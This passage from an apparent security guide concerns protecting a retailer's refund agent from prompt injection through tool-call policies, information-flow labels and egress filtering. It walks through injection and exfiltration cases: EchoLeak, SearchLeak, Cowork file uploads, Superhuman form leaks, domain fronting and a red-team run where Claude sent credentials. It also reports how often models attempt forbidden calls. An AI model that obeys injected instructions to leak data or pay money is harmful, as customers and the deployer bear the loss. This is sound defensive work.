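The payment service could cap refunds outside the agent's reach, but CoSAI, the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic and Microsoft don't make it responsible for offering a cap. CoSAI's eight roles don't include the operator of an outside tool, and it holds the application developer accountable for plugins and data connections. The Frontier Model Forum mentions tool providers but asks nothing of them. Anthropic suggests that NIST could describe safe defaults for tool developers, which would help but wouldn't be binding. For now, the retailer has to choose a payment service that already offers a cap and notice for itself when a tool changes.

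None of the four documents obliges a framework maintainer to accept a report of injection that crosses no stated boundary. CoSAI asks users to report anomalies but doesn't say who at the framework supplier must act on them. The Security Boulevard article, written by someone who works for a security company, says that AI vendors "almost universally" turned away his colleagues' reports about data theft and poisoned memories as outside their responsibility.

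Nobody commits to paying for the loss, either. CoSAI says that its framework "does not define consequences for accountability failures" and refers readers to law and contracts. The other three documents don't discuss compensation. If the agent pays out $900, the retailer loses $900 unless it recovers the money from the customer or has a contract that shifts the loss to someone else.

### Whether the law overrides a disclaimer

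Even if a maintainer states that it will not fix prompt injection, a statute could still require it to act. Two EU laws adopted in October 2024 come closest to doing this. They give regulators and injured consumers some power over suppliers, but do very little about the retailer's $900 loss.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, entered into force on 10 December 2024. It covers manufacturers that supply software on the EU market as a commercial activity. From 11 September 2026 they must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours. Their main duties start on 11 December 2027 and include secure default settings and handling vulnerabilities. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition doesn't depend on the boundaries a supplier states, so a commercial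 supplier can't avoid its duties under the act merely by listing something as "not a vulnerability by design". The act leaves open whether a model's tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources counts as a flaw in the framework around it.

The act doesn't apply to free software that nobody supplies commercially, and it sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", which are organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. Authorities cannot fine it for breaking these rules. A free framework could have a commercial manufacturer behind it, a steward, or neither, and a deployer should find out which before relying on the act.

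The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law and covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software as a product and overrides contract terms that exclude a supplier's liability under it. However, only natural persons can claim, so a company's financial loss isn't covered. They can claim only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property and the destruction of personal files. A leak of customer data doesn't trigger liability by itself. Free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt.

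Court decisions offer little guidance on injection. CoSAI cites the Air Canada case, in which a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 to a customer who had relied on its chatbot's wrong account of its bereavement policy. The ruling supports the view that a company is responsible to its customers for what its chatbot tells them, but nobody had attacked that chatbot, and the tribunal didn't decide whether the airline could recover the money from a supplier. CoSAI also mentions a customer who manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. That incident is much closer to injection, but CoSAI reports no ruling on it.

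US federal guidance on agents is voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to deployers. ("Super intelligence" is the term that US agencies now have to use for AI.) It recommends least privilege and strict network allowlists, which suit the refund agent. It also defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, but a footnote counts actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. If the agent paid $900 through its own error, the refund could be a control incident, but the same refund after an injected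 email would not be. A retailer that copied the definition into its incident plan would therefore leave out prompt injection, the attack it most needs to plan for.

On 27 October NIST added ten principles for agent identity. They include separating what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and recording its actions where it can't alter them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST says existing standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten, and a practical guide is still to come. The principles are useful as a specification, but a retailer can't cite them to compel a supplier to act.

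The firmest legal duty in this example falls on the retailer. If it handles the data of people in the EU and an injection leaks customer records, the General Data Protection Regulation requires it to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk to the customers is high, the retailer must tell them too. It can't transfer these duties to a framework maintainer, regardless of either party's policies.

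### The duties for the refund agent

The table assigns seven duties, assuming the retailer runs a free framework on a server it rents. It follows CoSAI's rule of one accountable party and assigns duties to people in named jobs, because a particular person has to do work such as checking logs.

| Duty | Owner | Evidence that it is done | If the owner declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching the framework | Lead engineer | Installed version, compared each week with published advisories | The agent stays off until someone else takes the job |
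| Choosing permissions | Developer who builds the agent | List of tools and credentials, with a reason and a review date for each | The agent gets no tools and only drafts replies |
| Policy on refunds | Finance director | Signed rule with the $200 limit, and a test in which a $201 refund fails | The limit is zero |
| Network rules | Network administrator | List of permitted destinations, and a failed test connection to one that is not on it | The agent loses access to customer records |
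| Approvals | Support manager | Names of approvers and their deputies, and a record of decisions, including refusals | The agent prepares refunds and staff pay them by hand |
| Log retention | Compliance officer | A refund record retrieved from the oldest day that the logs should cover | The agent loses the refund tool, because nobody could reconstruct a loss |
| Incident notice | Legal counsel | Contact list and the timed results of a practice run | The chief executive takes the duty, since the law holds the company to it anyway |

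The last column keeps a refused duty from being forgotten. If nobody will take responsibility for approvals, the agent shouldn't keep the power that made them necessary. The retailer loses some convenience, but it can choose when to make the change instead of making it after a fraud.

The lead engineer is responsible for patching but depends on the maintainers to write the fix. If they refuse because the problem doesn't cross a security boundary they recognise, the engineer still has to disable the feature or put a check in front of it. The work remains open until the engineer has done so, even if the maintainers have closed the report.

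A small shop may assign several of these duties to one person, but whoever approves refunds shouldn't be able to raise the limit alone. Otherwise, a single deceived or dishonest employee could undo both protections.

The incident row should cover messages coming in as well as notices going out. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents. A customer who receives someone else's order details may know about the leak before the retailer does. A message to the ordinary support address would go to the agent that caused the leak, so the retailer needs a separate address that a person reads.

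Some rows change if the retailer pays for a managed platform. The supplier would then be responsible for patching, and the contract should set a deadline for installing fixes and what the supplier owes if it misses that deadline. CoSAI suggests asking an agent supplier for documents on how the agent behaves and how people can override it, along with a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor examines a company's controls over a period. For an agent as independent as this one, CoSAI also expects a test of the emergency stop every month or after each deployment. A volunteer project is unlikely to have an audit report, and the retailer has no contract that would let it demand one.

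The retailer remains responsible for the finance director's row under any contract. A signed rule doesn't stop a payment by itself, so the evidence includes a failed $201 refund.

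## Checking every tool call against a fixed policy

Blocking a $201 refund every time requires ordinary code that reads the amount in each tool call and stops any call over the limit before it reaches the payment service. Deployers usually have to add that code themselves.

### Why a valid argument is not a permitted one

Agent frameworks generally come with capability gating, which limits an agent to a list of tools. They also tend to check the form of the arguments, for example that a refund amount is a number. Both $35 and $900 would pass that check, but it can't determine whether this customer may have $900 back for this order. That requires per-call authorisation. In *LACUNA*, a system that checks model-written code before running it, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that ordinary types constrain the form of an action but don't determine whether it is authorised.

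In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what share of attacks a list of permitted tools rules out on its own. They assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and asked whether any permitted series of calls would reach the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office and banking tasks, a tool list written for each task ruled out 83% to 87% of attacks, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of much longer tasks, it ruled out only 32% of 212 attacks, because the researchers had chosen attacks that use the same tools as the task. The camera refund is such an attack, since the agent needs the refund tool to do its job.

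### An audit of three frameworks

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) looked for per-call authorisation in LangChain and its companion LangGraph, in LlamaIndex, and in the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. In June 2026 he read fixed versions of their public source code to see whether, after the model writes a tool call, any code compares the call's actual values with a policy and refuses the call if the comparison fails. All three projects had capability gating by default, but none had this check.

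LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually validates the form of the arguments, and runs the tool. Developers can attach callbacks, but these observe the call and can't reliably block it. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then passes it the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns an error message to the model but raises no security alert. Stripe's toolkit lets the deployer restrict the kinds of action allowed and what the access key can do. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies.

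To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared tool call to change a shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system. When he put his own control, ScopeGate, in front of the tool, ScopeGate blocked the same call.

The audit has limits, most of which he states himself. He tested no live service and didn't see the internals of Stripe's remote server, which may add checks. He also doesn't call his findings vulnerabilities. The frameworks leave authorisation to developers, who can add it, for instance through LangChain's optional step for human approval. He has an interest in the result because ScopeGate fills the gap he reports, but anyone can read the same code and run his demonstration.

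### How often models attempt a forbidden call

Mellafe Zuvic also reports a test of how often 27 models attempt unauthorised calls, since a missing check does little harm if they never do. The injected text presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. The test environment blocked every real effect, so these rates measure attempts rather than breaches. They indicate how often an external check would have had to block a call.

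Individual models differed widely from these averages. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air attempted the action every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. The author sorted the models into the two groups himself, by whether their cost suits high-volume work, and the source gives no confidence interval for the gap between the groups. A retailer with 2,000 emails a day has an obvious financial reason to choose a model from the cheaper group.

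The attacker's wording also affects how often a model attempts a forbidden action. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large did so in 2.7% of trials when the injection was crude and in 45.9% when it seemed to serve the task. For GLM-4.7, the rate rose from 28.3% to 100%. The scenarios came from one author and each was a single exchange, so the exact rates may not carry over to a support desk. Still, a retailer that tested its agent with only crude injections could badly underestimate the risk.

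### The ScopeGate procedure

ScopeGate receives the name of the tool, the argument values and some trusted context, and answers "allow" or "deny". No model takes part in the decision. The checks run in this order:

1. Scope. If the policy doesn't list the tool, ScopeGate refuses the call.
2. Argument values. Where the policy has an allowlist for an argument, the proposed value must be on it. An unverified payout account fails here, however well-formed it is.
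3. Money ceiling. For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number from zero up to the ceiling.
4. Idempotency. For some actions the policy requires a key, a unique reference by which the receiving service can recognise a repeated request. The key must come from trusted context, and ScopeGate refuses a call without one.
5. Default deny. Only a call that has passed every check goes through. If the code runs into an error at any stage, ScopeGate refuses.

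An early version of the third check rejected any amount greater than the ceiling. Computers have a special value for undefined results, which never counts as greater than any number, so that version let it through. The current version accepts an amount only if it lies within the permitted range. OpenClaw's maintainers made the same change when they replaced their list of protected settings with an allowlist.

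The published procedure's ceiling applies to each call separately, so any limit on the sum of several calls has to be enforced elsewhere. The idempotency check confirms only that a key is present, so the payment service has to recognise repeats.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) formally sets out four requirements for any such check: the same inputs must always produce the same decision, a missing policy must lead to refusal, no call may run without permission, and every decision must leave a signed record. The third requirement is the easiest to break in practice. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, point out that checking a call's arguments achieves little if the agent's software can reach the outside service by another route. In their design, only a separate program can contact outside services, and it first verifies that the request is exactly the one the policy approved. The retailer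 can apply the main idea by storing the payment key with the checking service instead of on the machine where the agent runs.

Checking every tool call against a fixed policy moves trust from the model to other components. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), which compares monitors for tool calls, lists the monitor, the policy, the tools and the approval channel among those that must be sound.

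### Why the policy must not come from the model

Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy derive from model output, directly or indirectly. His reason is that ScopeGate compares the account in a proposed call with a list of verified accounts. If a model could add to that list, one injection could change both the account and the list.

Such a dependence can arise unintentionally. Suppose a model summarises each email into case notes, and the refund check reads the customer's limit from those notes. An attacker who emails to claim that a manager approved $1,000 might get that figure into the notes, and the check would then compare the requested refund with a limit the attacker had supplied.

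Tiffany and colleagues' Sapien instead uses a model to write a new policy for each task. Before the agent starts work, that model sees only the user's request and the tool documentation, so text injected into an email or web page can't influence the policy. But when a request hands part of the job to an outside source, as in "complete the items on my TODO list", Sapien writes that part of the policy after the agent has fetched the source. In their security test, Tiffany and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls such a source can obtain any permission. *ToolFence* (2026) also keeps untrusted content away from its policy-writing model, and checks the concrete values against the policy again when the agent makes each call. The argument for writing a policy per task is that a general assistant needs different permissions for different jobs. "Refund the person who sent me money last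 week" requires a payment tool and "summarize my inbox" doesn't, but a policy fixed in advance has to allow payments in both cases or in neither.

That argument is persuasive for an assistant with one honest owner. At a support desk, the request comes from the customer, who may be the attacker, so a policy written from the customer's email could let an attacker set the rules. The refund agent also does only one job, so people can write its rules once. Mellafe Zuvic would not let a model even help draft them. That seems stricter than necessary for half a dozen rules if the finance director reads and signs each one, but sensible for a long list of account numbers that nobody will check line by line.

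Sapien's policies can refer to the results of earlier calls. For example, a policy can permit a payment only to a sender and for an amount that appear in the transaction history. These policies ruled out 65% of the 212 Toolathlon attacks, twice as many as the tool lists did. The retailer can likewise make its refund rule depend on the order record.

### What zero failures in a small test can support

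Mellafe Zuvic wrote 48 calls designed to get past ScopeGate, with altered spellings, wrong data types, odd amounts and missing keys. The version he reports on allowed none of them. He then had a model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told it the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of the model's unauthorised attempts. The other rounds produced nine malformed calls and two harmless ones. In a test of legitimate use, ScopeGate allowed all ten calls.

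The 29 attempts weren't independent samples of what attackers do, because one model made them all and learned as it went. The author also chose the 48 calls himself and used them to find and fix the fault in the money check. Even if the samples had been independent, zero successes in 29 attempts would be compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true success rate of almost 10%. Zero wrong refusals in ten would be compatible with a rate of 26%, which at 300 refunds a day would mean nearly 80 customers turned away.

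A percentage is also a poor measure for code that always gives the same answer to the same call, because an attacker who finds a gap can use it every time. The tests are good evidence that ScopeGate handles the mistakes on the author's list, and he claims no more than that. The decision procedure is only about 20 lines long, so a deployer should read all of it in addition to running tests.

### Labels that follow the data

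ScopeGate checks values but has no record of where they came from. Information-flow control keeps that record by attaching labels to data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to agents in a system called FIDES. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can simply be public or secret, or can list the people allowed to read the data.

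When the agent combines data, the result takes the most restrictive label. In the paper's notation, trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. When labels list who may read the data, the combined label is the intersection of those lists. For example, if a customer and the staff may read an order record but only the staff may read a fraud note, a text that draws on both has the label {customer, staff} ∩ {staff} = {staff}, so the agent may not send it to the customer. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's context influenced its answer, so the answer gets the combined label of everything the model read.

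FIDES checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. One basic rule permits an action with consequences only if the call and its arguments are trusted. Another lets data be sent out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts public bug reports. The tool that fetches a report labels the text untrusted. Suppose the report contains an injection, and the model follows it and opens a file of secrets. FIDES allows this, but the contents arrive labeled "private", and the whole session then counts as private. When the model tries to publish the secrets in a comment, FIDES blocks the call before the tool runs, because the comment tool accepts only public data. FIDES would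 also block a call to the tool for changing files, which isn't allowed to run while untrusted text is in the session. The developer can have FIDES request human approval instead of blocking either call.

These checks don't depend on the model noticing the attack, but the developer must label every source, because FIDES treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the retailer forgot to label its mailbox, FIDES would treat every customer's email as trusted. Microsoft acknowledges the problem and has asked developers whether the default should be "untrusted".

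The refund agent has a more basic difficulty, because every session begins with a stranger's email, which makes the rest of the session untrusted. A refund tool that accepts only trusted sessions would block the $900 refund and all 300 honest ones. Costa and colleagues found a similar problem in AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-4o, an agent without policy checks completed 98.8% of them, and FIDES with checks completed 52.5%. The policy was meant to block many of the tasks that failed, because they told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The checks did stop every attack that broke the policy. OpenAI's o1 completed more tasks than GPT-4o across the benchmark, and both models are now old, so the size of the loss may have changed.

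The FIDES paper offers a partial solution in which a second model with no tools reads the untrusted text and may return only a yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. Such an answer can carry very little of the attacker's text, so a policy can accept it. For the refund agent, the second model could report whether the customer wants a refund and for which of their own orders. Ordinary code would then take the amount from the order record. A dishonest email could still produce a "yes", but so could a plain request for a refund.

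Confidentiality labels suit the retailer better because they can keep one customer's order details out of a message to another. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) recommends that the check take the destination from the tool's registration and ignore any destination or label that the model writes.

### CaMeL and its cost in completed tasks

CaMeL, an earlier design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, goes further by keeping untrusted text out of the planning. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that one model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model, without tools, extracts facts from emails and documents. A custom interpreter runs the program, records the source of each value, and applies rules such as "send email only to a trusted address". Willison called it the first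 credible defence that didn't rely on more AI, but worried that people would have to write and maintain the rules.

Agents have completed considerably fewer tasks under this kind of control. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran teams of agents on 112 tasks with and without CaMeL. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because CaMeL's program is fixed before any data is read. If an order record shows that the case needs an extra step, the program can't add one.

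In one security test, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every attack that still worked did so through a handover in which one agent put untrusted text into its instructions to the next. A retailer that splits its support desk among several agents would need to keep the labels on text intact as it passes between them.

For a single refund agent, CaMeL's planning model may be unnecessary. It would write much the same program for every email, so a developer could write that program once and use a model only to read the emails.

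### The refund agent's rules

The retailer's policy can be short. The table shows how it applies to a customer's request for $35 back on a damaged $60 kettle and to the email meant to get $900 for the camera.

| Rule | $35 for the kettle | $900 for the camera |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may call only order lookup, reply and refund | Passes | Passes |
| The order belongs to the customer whose verified address opened the case | Passes | Passes |
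| Money goes back to the original payment method | Passes | Passes |
| Refunds on one order total no more than $200, and no more than the customer paid | Passes, no earlier refunds | Refused |
| The request has a key that the case system generated | Passes | Not reached |
| All refunds in a day total no more than $60,000 | Passes | Not reached |
| Anything else, including an error, goes to staff | Refund paid | Sent to staff |

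The camera email fooled the model, which proposed the full refund. The buyer owned the order, so a check on ownership alone would have allowed the refund. The policy blocked the call because code compared $900 with a number that the email couldn't change.

Every fact in the table comes from the order database, the case system or the payment service. The customer's address comes from the mail server, which can authenticate senders, and never from the text of the message. The refund tool has no argument for a destination account, so the model cannot choose where the money goes. Tiffany and colleagues note that narrow tools like this are much easier to constrain than general ones. Rules can tightly restrict an order number and an amount, but they can do little to restrict a tool that runs any program the model writes.

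The limit on total refunds per order catches a series of refunds that each fall under the per-call ceiling but together add up to too much. It is reliable only if the checking service records each refund before considering the next. Otherwise, two calls that arrive together could each pass even though their sum exceeds the limit.

Rules can also be too broad. In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) tested a policy check for agents on personal computers with 14 calls and got the expected decision in 13. In the other, a rule against deleting the whole disk also matched a temporary folder, so the check refused an action it should have sent to a person. The retailer should therefore test each rule with both a call that should pass and one that should fail.

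### Harm that the rules allow

Suppose a customer falsely reports that a $150 coat never arrived, and adds text that persuades the agent to skip its usual questions. The policy permits the refund because the order is hers, the amount is under $200, and she has had no earlier refund. The policy cannot establish whether the coat arrived, and a rule requiring proof from the courier would help only when the courier's record is correct.

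Ma and Schmid don't claim that every action their policy allows is the one the user wanted. Tiffany and colleagues found that, of the attacks Sapien's policies failed to rule out, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of content, usually text that the agent wrote, such as a message or a file. The refund agent's replies have the same weakness. The rules can make sure that a reply goes to the right customer, but they can't check whether it promises a refund that the company doesn't owe.

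The policy can only limit the amount of this kind of harm. Without a daily cap, an agent that paid $200 in response to each of 2,000 emails would lose $400,000 in a day. An ordinary day has about 300 honest refunds of at most $200 each, so a cap of $60,000 wouldn't interfere with them. The finance director could set it much lower after looking at past refunds, but an attacker who used up a tight cap would leave honest customers waiting until staff stepped in.

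## Limiting where the agent can send data

The refund rules cap how much money an attacker can extract with an injected email, but the agent also reads customers' names, addresses and purchases. To steal that data, an attacker has to get it out of the retailer's systems, usually over a network connection. Egress filtering limits where the agent's environment can connect. It works below the level of tool calls, so it can also stop connections not covered by any tool-call policy, such as one a script opens while it runs.

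### From packets to requests

Data leaves a computer in packets, each marked with a numerical destination address. The simplest filter discards every packet whose address is not on an allowlist, a policy called default deny. A list of forbidden destinations would be much weaker, because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes.

Numerical addresses make a poor allowlist, however, because hosting companies serve many unrelated sites from the same address, and a site can move to a new one without notice. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* describes a packet filter in a ready-made container for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The filter permits a handful of services, including GitHub and the npm package registry. Formal, a vendor in this field, points out that the filter can't control what the agent does on those services.

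Most agent sandboxes therefore use a proxy, a program that receives each request and forwards it if the rules allow. This works only if the proxy is the only way out, because otherwise a program could ignore it and connect directly. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a design in which sandboxed programs can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox. Docker's agent sandboxes take the same approach and block other kinds of connection.

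The filter has to cover domain name lookups too. Before a computer connects to a named site, it asks a name server for the site's numerical address, and that query may be passed on to a server run by the domain's owner. The name in the query can carry data out even if the filter then blocks the connection. It is safer to have the proxy look up names, after checking them against the allowlist, and to give the agent's environment no other name server. The proxy should also refuse a listed name that resolves to an address inside the retailer's own network, unless the retailer has deliberately allowed that system.

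Almost all web traffic is encrypted with a protocol called TLS, so the deployer also has to decide whether the proxy should decrypt it.

| Filter | What it can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Packet filter | Numerical address and port | Which site at that address |
| Proxy without decryption | The requested host name, the amount of data and the time | Page or path, account, content |
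| Proxy with decryption | All of these, plus the path, the type of request, the credentials and the content | What the content means, or whether someone has disguised it |

Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the host name of each request but doesn't decrypt the traffic, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. The program making the request supplies that name. Anthropic warns that a program can sometimes get around the filter through domain fronting, in which the visible name belongs to a permitted site but the encrypted request is for another.

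A proxy that decrypts can compare the two names. But the agent's machine then has to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read every password and customer record that passes through it. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, McKerchar adds that decryption can be expensive and that network controls fail in ways that are hard to debug. These drawbacks are considerable for a company with hundreds of agents, but much smaller for one refund agent with five destinations.

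### Every route out

A filter only controls traffic that passes through it, and agents usually have several routes to the network. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but according to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) still run directly on the user's machine. GitHub says that the firewall for its Copilot coding agent also doesn't apply to MCP servers, or to the steps that prepare the agent's environment. Someone who reads only that the sandbox or firewall is on could easily assume that it covers everything.

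Tools that fetch web pages need their own rules. Anthropic tried to stop its fetch tool from leaking data by refusing addresses the model had composed. The tool could visit only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described a way around this that Ayush Paul had found. The rule checked where each address came from, but the model could still leak information through its choice of which links to follow. Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links inside fetched pages.

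A browser tool with an allowlist can still leak data. In November 2025, the default allowlist for the browser in Google's Antigravity included a public service that anyone can use to record incoming requests.

Remote tool servers make their own connections from their own networks. The retailer's filter can confirm that the agent contacted the mail service, but the mail service can then deliver a message to anyone, so the tool-call policy has to check the recipient. When a supplier hosts the whole agent, the traffic may never pass through the customer's filter. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of ShadowLeak, a flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from the supplier's servers, so the customer's monitoring could miss it. Researchers reported the flaw in June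 2025, and it was fixed in early August.

The route that is easiest to overlook is the program that displays the agent's output. If an answer contains an image stored on another site, the reader's browser or mail program requests the image, and the address in that request can carry data even though the agent's own machine makes no connection.

### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

The EchoLeak vulnerability affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain how one email from an outsider could lead Copilot to put private data into the address of an image in a later answer. The user's program loaded the image automatically, so nobody had to click anything.

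Microsoft's injection detector and its filter for external links both missed what the attacker had written. The browser's allowlist for images would have blocked an unknown site, but the list included a Microsoft service that could fetch content from elsewhere, and the browser couldn't check where that service would send the request.

Aim Security found the flaw and reported it privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before anyone published it, and customers had nothing to install. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers.

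A year later, researchers found much the same weakness in Copilot's enterprise search. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) notes that phishing protection and link filters may therefore have difficulty detecting it. Copilot made its answers safe to display only after it had finished writing them, and by then the browser had already loaded the image. The image allowlist included Bing, which could also fetch content from other sites. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it.

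More cases have come up since EchoLeak. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to its own user without approval. When the user opened one of these messages, images in it could leak data. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an incident summary marked as AI-generated, lists another Copilot flaw that Microsoft patched in August.

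These were all demonstrations by researchers, and McKerchar says the best-known cases were too. He also cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. The lack of a high-profile attack so far is therefore only mildly reassuring.

The retailer's support staff could face the same problem as Copilot's users. If the agent writes case notes and the staff's software loads remote images from them, loading those images can send data out of the network. A strict filter on the agent's server would not prevent this, because the requests come from the staff's computers.

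### Sandboxing and credential isolation

An agent that can change its machine's network settings may be able to turn off the filter. A sandbox prevents this by limiting programs' access to files and the network. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can open only the folders the user has chosen.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026. A researcher persuaded an employee to run a prompt in Claude Code that looked like routine setup work but also told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had entered the instructions, a detector had nothing unusual to catch. Anthropic concludes that only restrictions in the agent's environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credential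 files out of reach and blocking the outgoing request.

Claude Code's sandbox does all of this only if someone configures it. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including the usual credential files. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may propose running it outside the sandbox, which requires the user's approval. An administrator can change all three behaviours.

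Isolation also makes monitoring harder for the security team. Anthropic's corporate customers asked why their security software couldn't look inside Cowork's virtual machine, and the answer was that the barrier around the agent also blocks that software. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits they are no substitute for live monitoring.

Because a sandbox doesn't protect the credentials that the agent needs for its work, credential isolation keeps them in a separate process. When the agent requests an operation, that process takes the credential from secure storage, adds it to the request and returns only the result. The agent never has the credential, so injected text can't make the agent reveal it.

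McKerchar points out that if the agent still writes the request in this arrangement, it might direct it to an attacker's server, and a general-purpose proxy would attach the key. Each key should therefore work for only one destination. In his stricter version, a "sealed" tool, the agent chooses an operation and supplies values, and a separate program builds the whole request. He found no single project that fully offers this. The retailer already has most of it if the service that checks refunds also holds the payment key, as the previous section recommended. A hijacked agent could still ask for refunds within the rules, but the attacker couldn't take the key and use it elsewhere.

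### What a destination rule lets through

If the filter denies by default and covers every route, the agent cannot send data directly to an unlisted destination, even after a successful injection. The filter still blocks the connection after thousands of attempts, whereas a model that resists the early attempts may fail on a later one. The filter would not stop the $900 refund, because the agent needs access to the payment service.

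Anthropic at first claimed in *Beyond permission prompts* that sandboxing ensures "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". A January 2026 finding about Claude Cowork showed that this claim was too strong.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. Cowork's proxy blocked most of the internet but had to allow Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to run. In the demonstration, a document with hidden instructions led Cowork to upload a confidential loan file to that service under the attacker's account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its list and it had no rule about whose account would receive the file. No step required a person's approval. According to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic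 had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

Anthropic has since fixed it with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine. In its later account, Anthropic writes that an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant", because an attacker may be able to use every function on a permitted domain. For example, an entry for a file-sharing service permits uploads to every account there, including strangers' accounts.

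A destination rule also does not restrict what a request contains. In January 2026 Willison reported a flaw in Superhuman, an email assistant. Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts online forms, so an email with injected instructions could make the assistant submit the contents of other emails to an attacker's form. Superhuman issued a fix. Any free-text field on a permitted service, such as a payment note or the body of an email, could leak data in a similar way.

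### Narrower rules and their costs

Anthropic's fix for Cowork is a tenant restriction, which limits the agent to one customer's account on a shared service. The retailer can combine this with credential isolation by having the proxy remove any key the agent supplies and insert the retailer's own. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to do this, and someone has to write a rule for each service because services identify accounts differently. Anthropic also warns that its own custom proxy failed in Cowork, while the standard isolation software held. A retailer should therefore use an established proxy and keep its own additions short.

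Another option is to permit only requests that read data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes such a setting for the cloud version of its coding agent, Codex. The setting blocks the request types normally used to upload or change anything. This stops ordinary file uploads, but a read request can still carry data in its address, and Superhuman's data left through such a request. The setting also rules out any service on which the agent has to change something, such as the payment service.

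Path rules allow access to only part of a site. GitHub's firewall, for example, can allow one project's folder on a package server and block the rest of the server. These rules are useful when a supplier gives each customer a separate path. They break when the supplier reorganises its addresses, so someone has to be available to update them.

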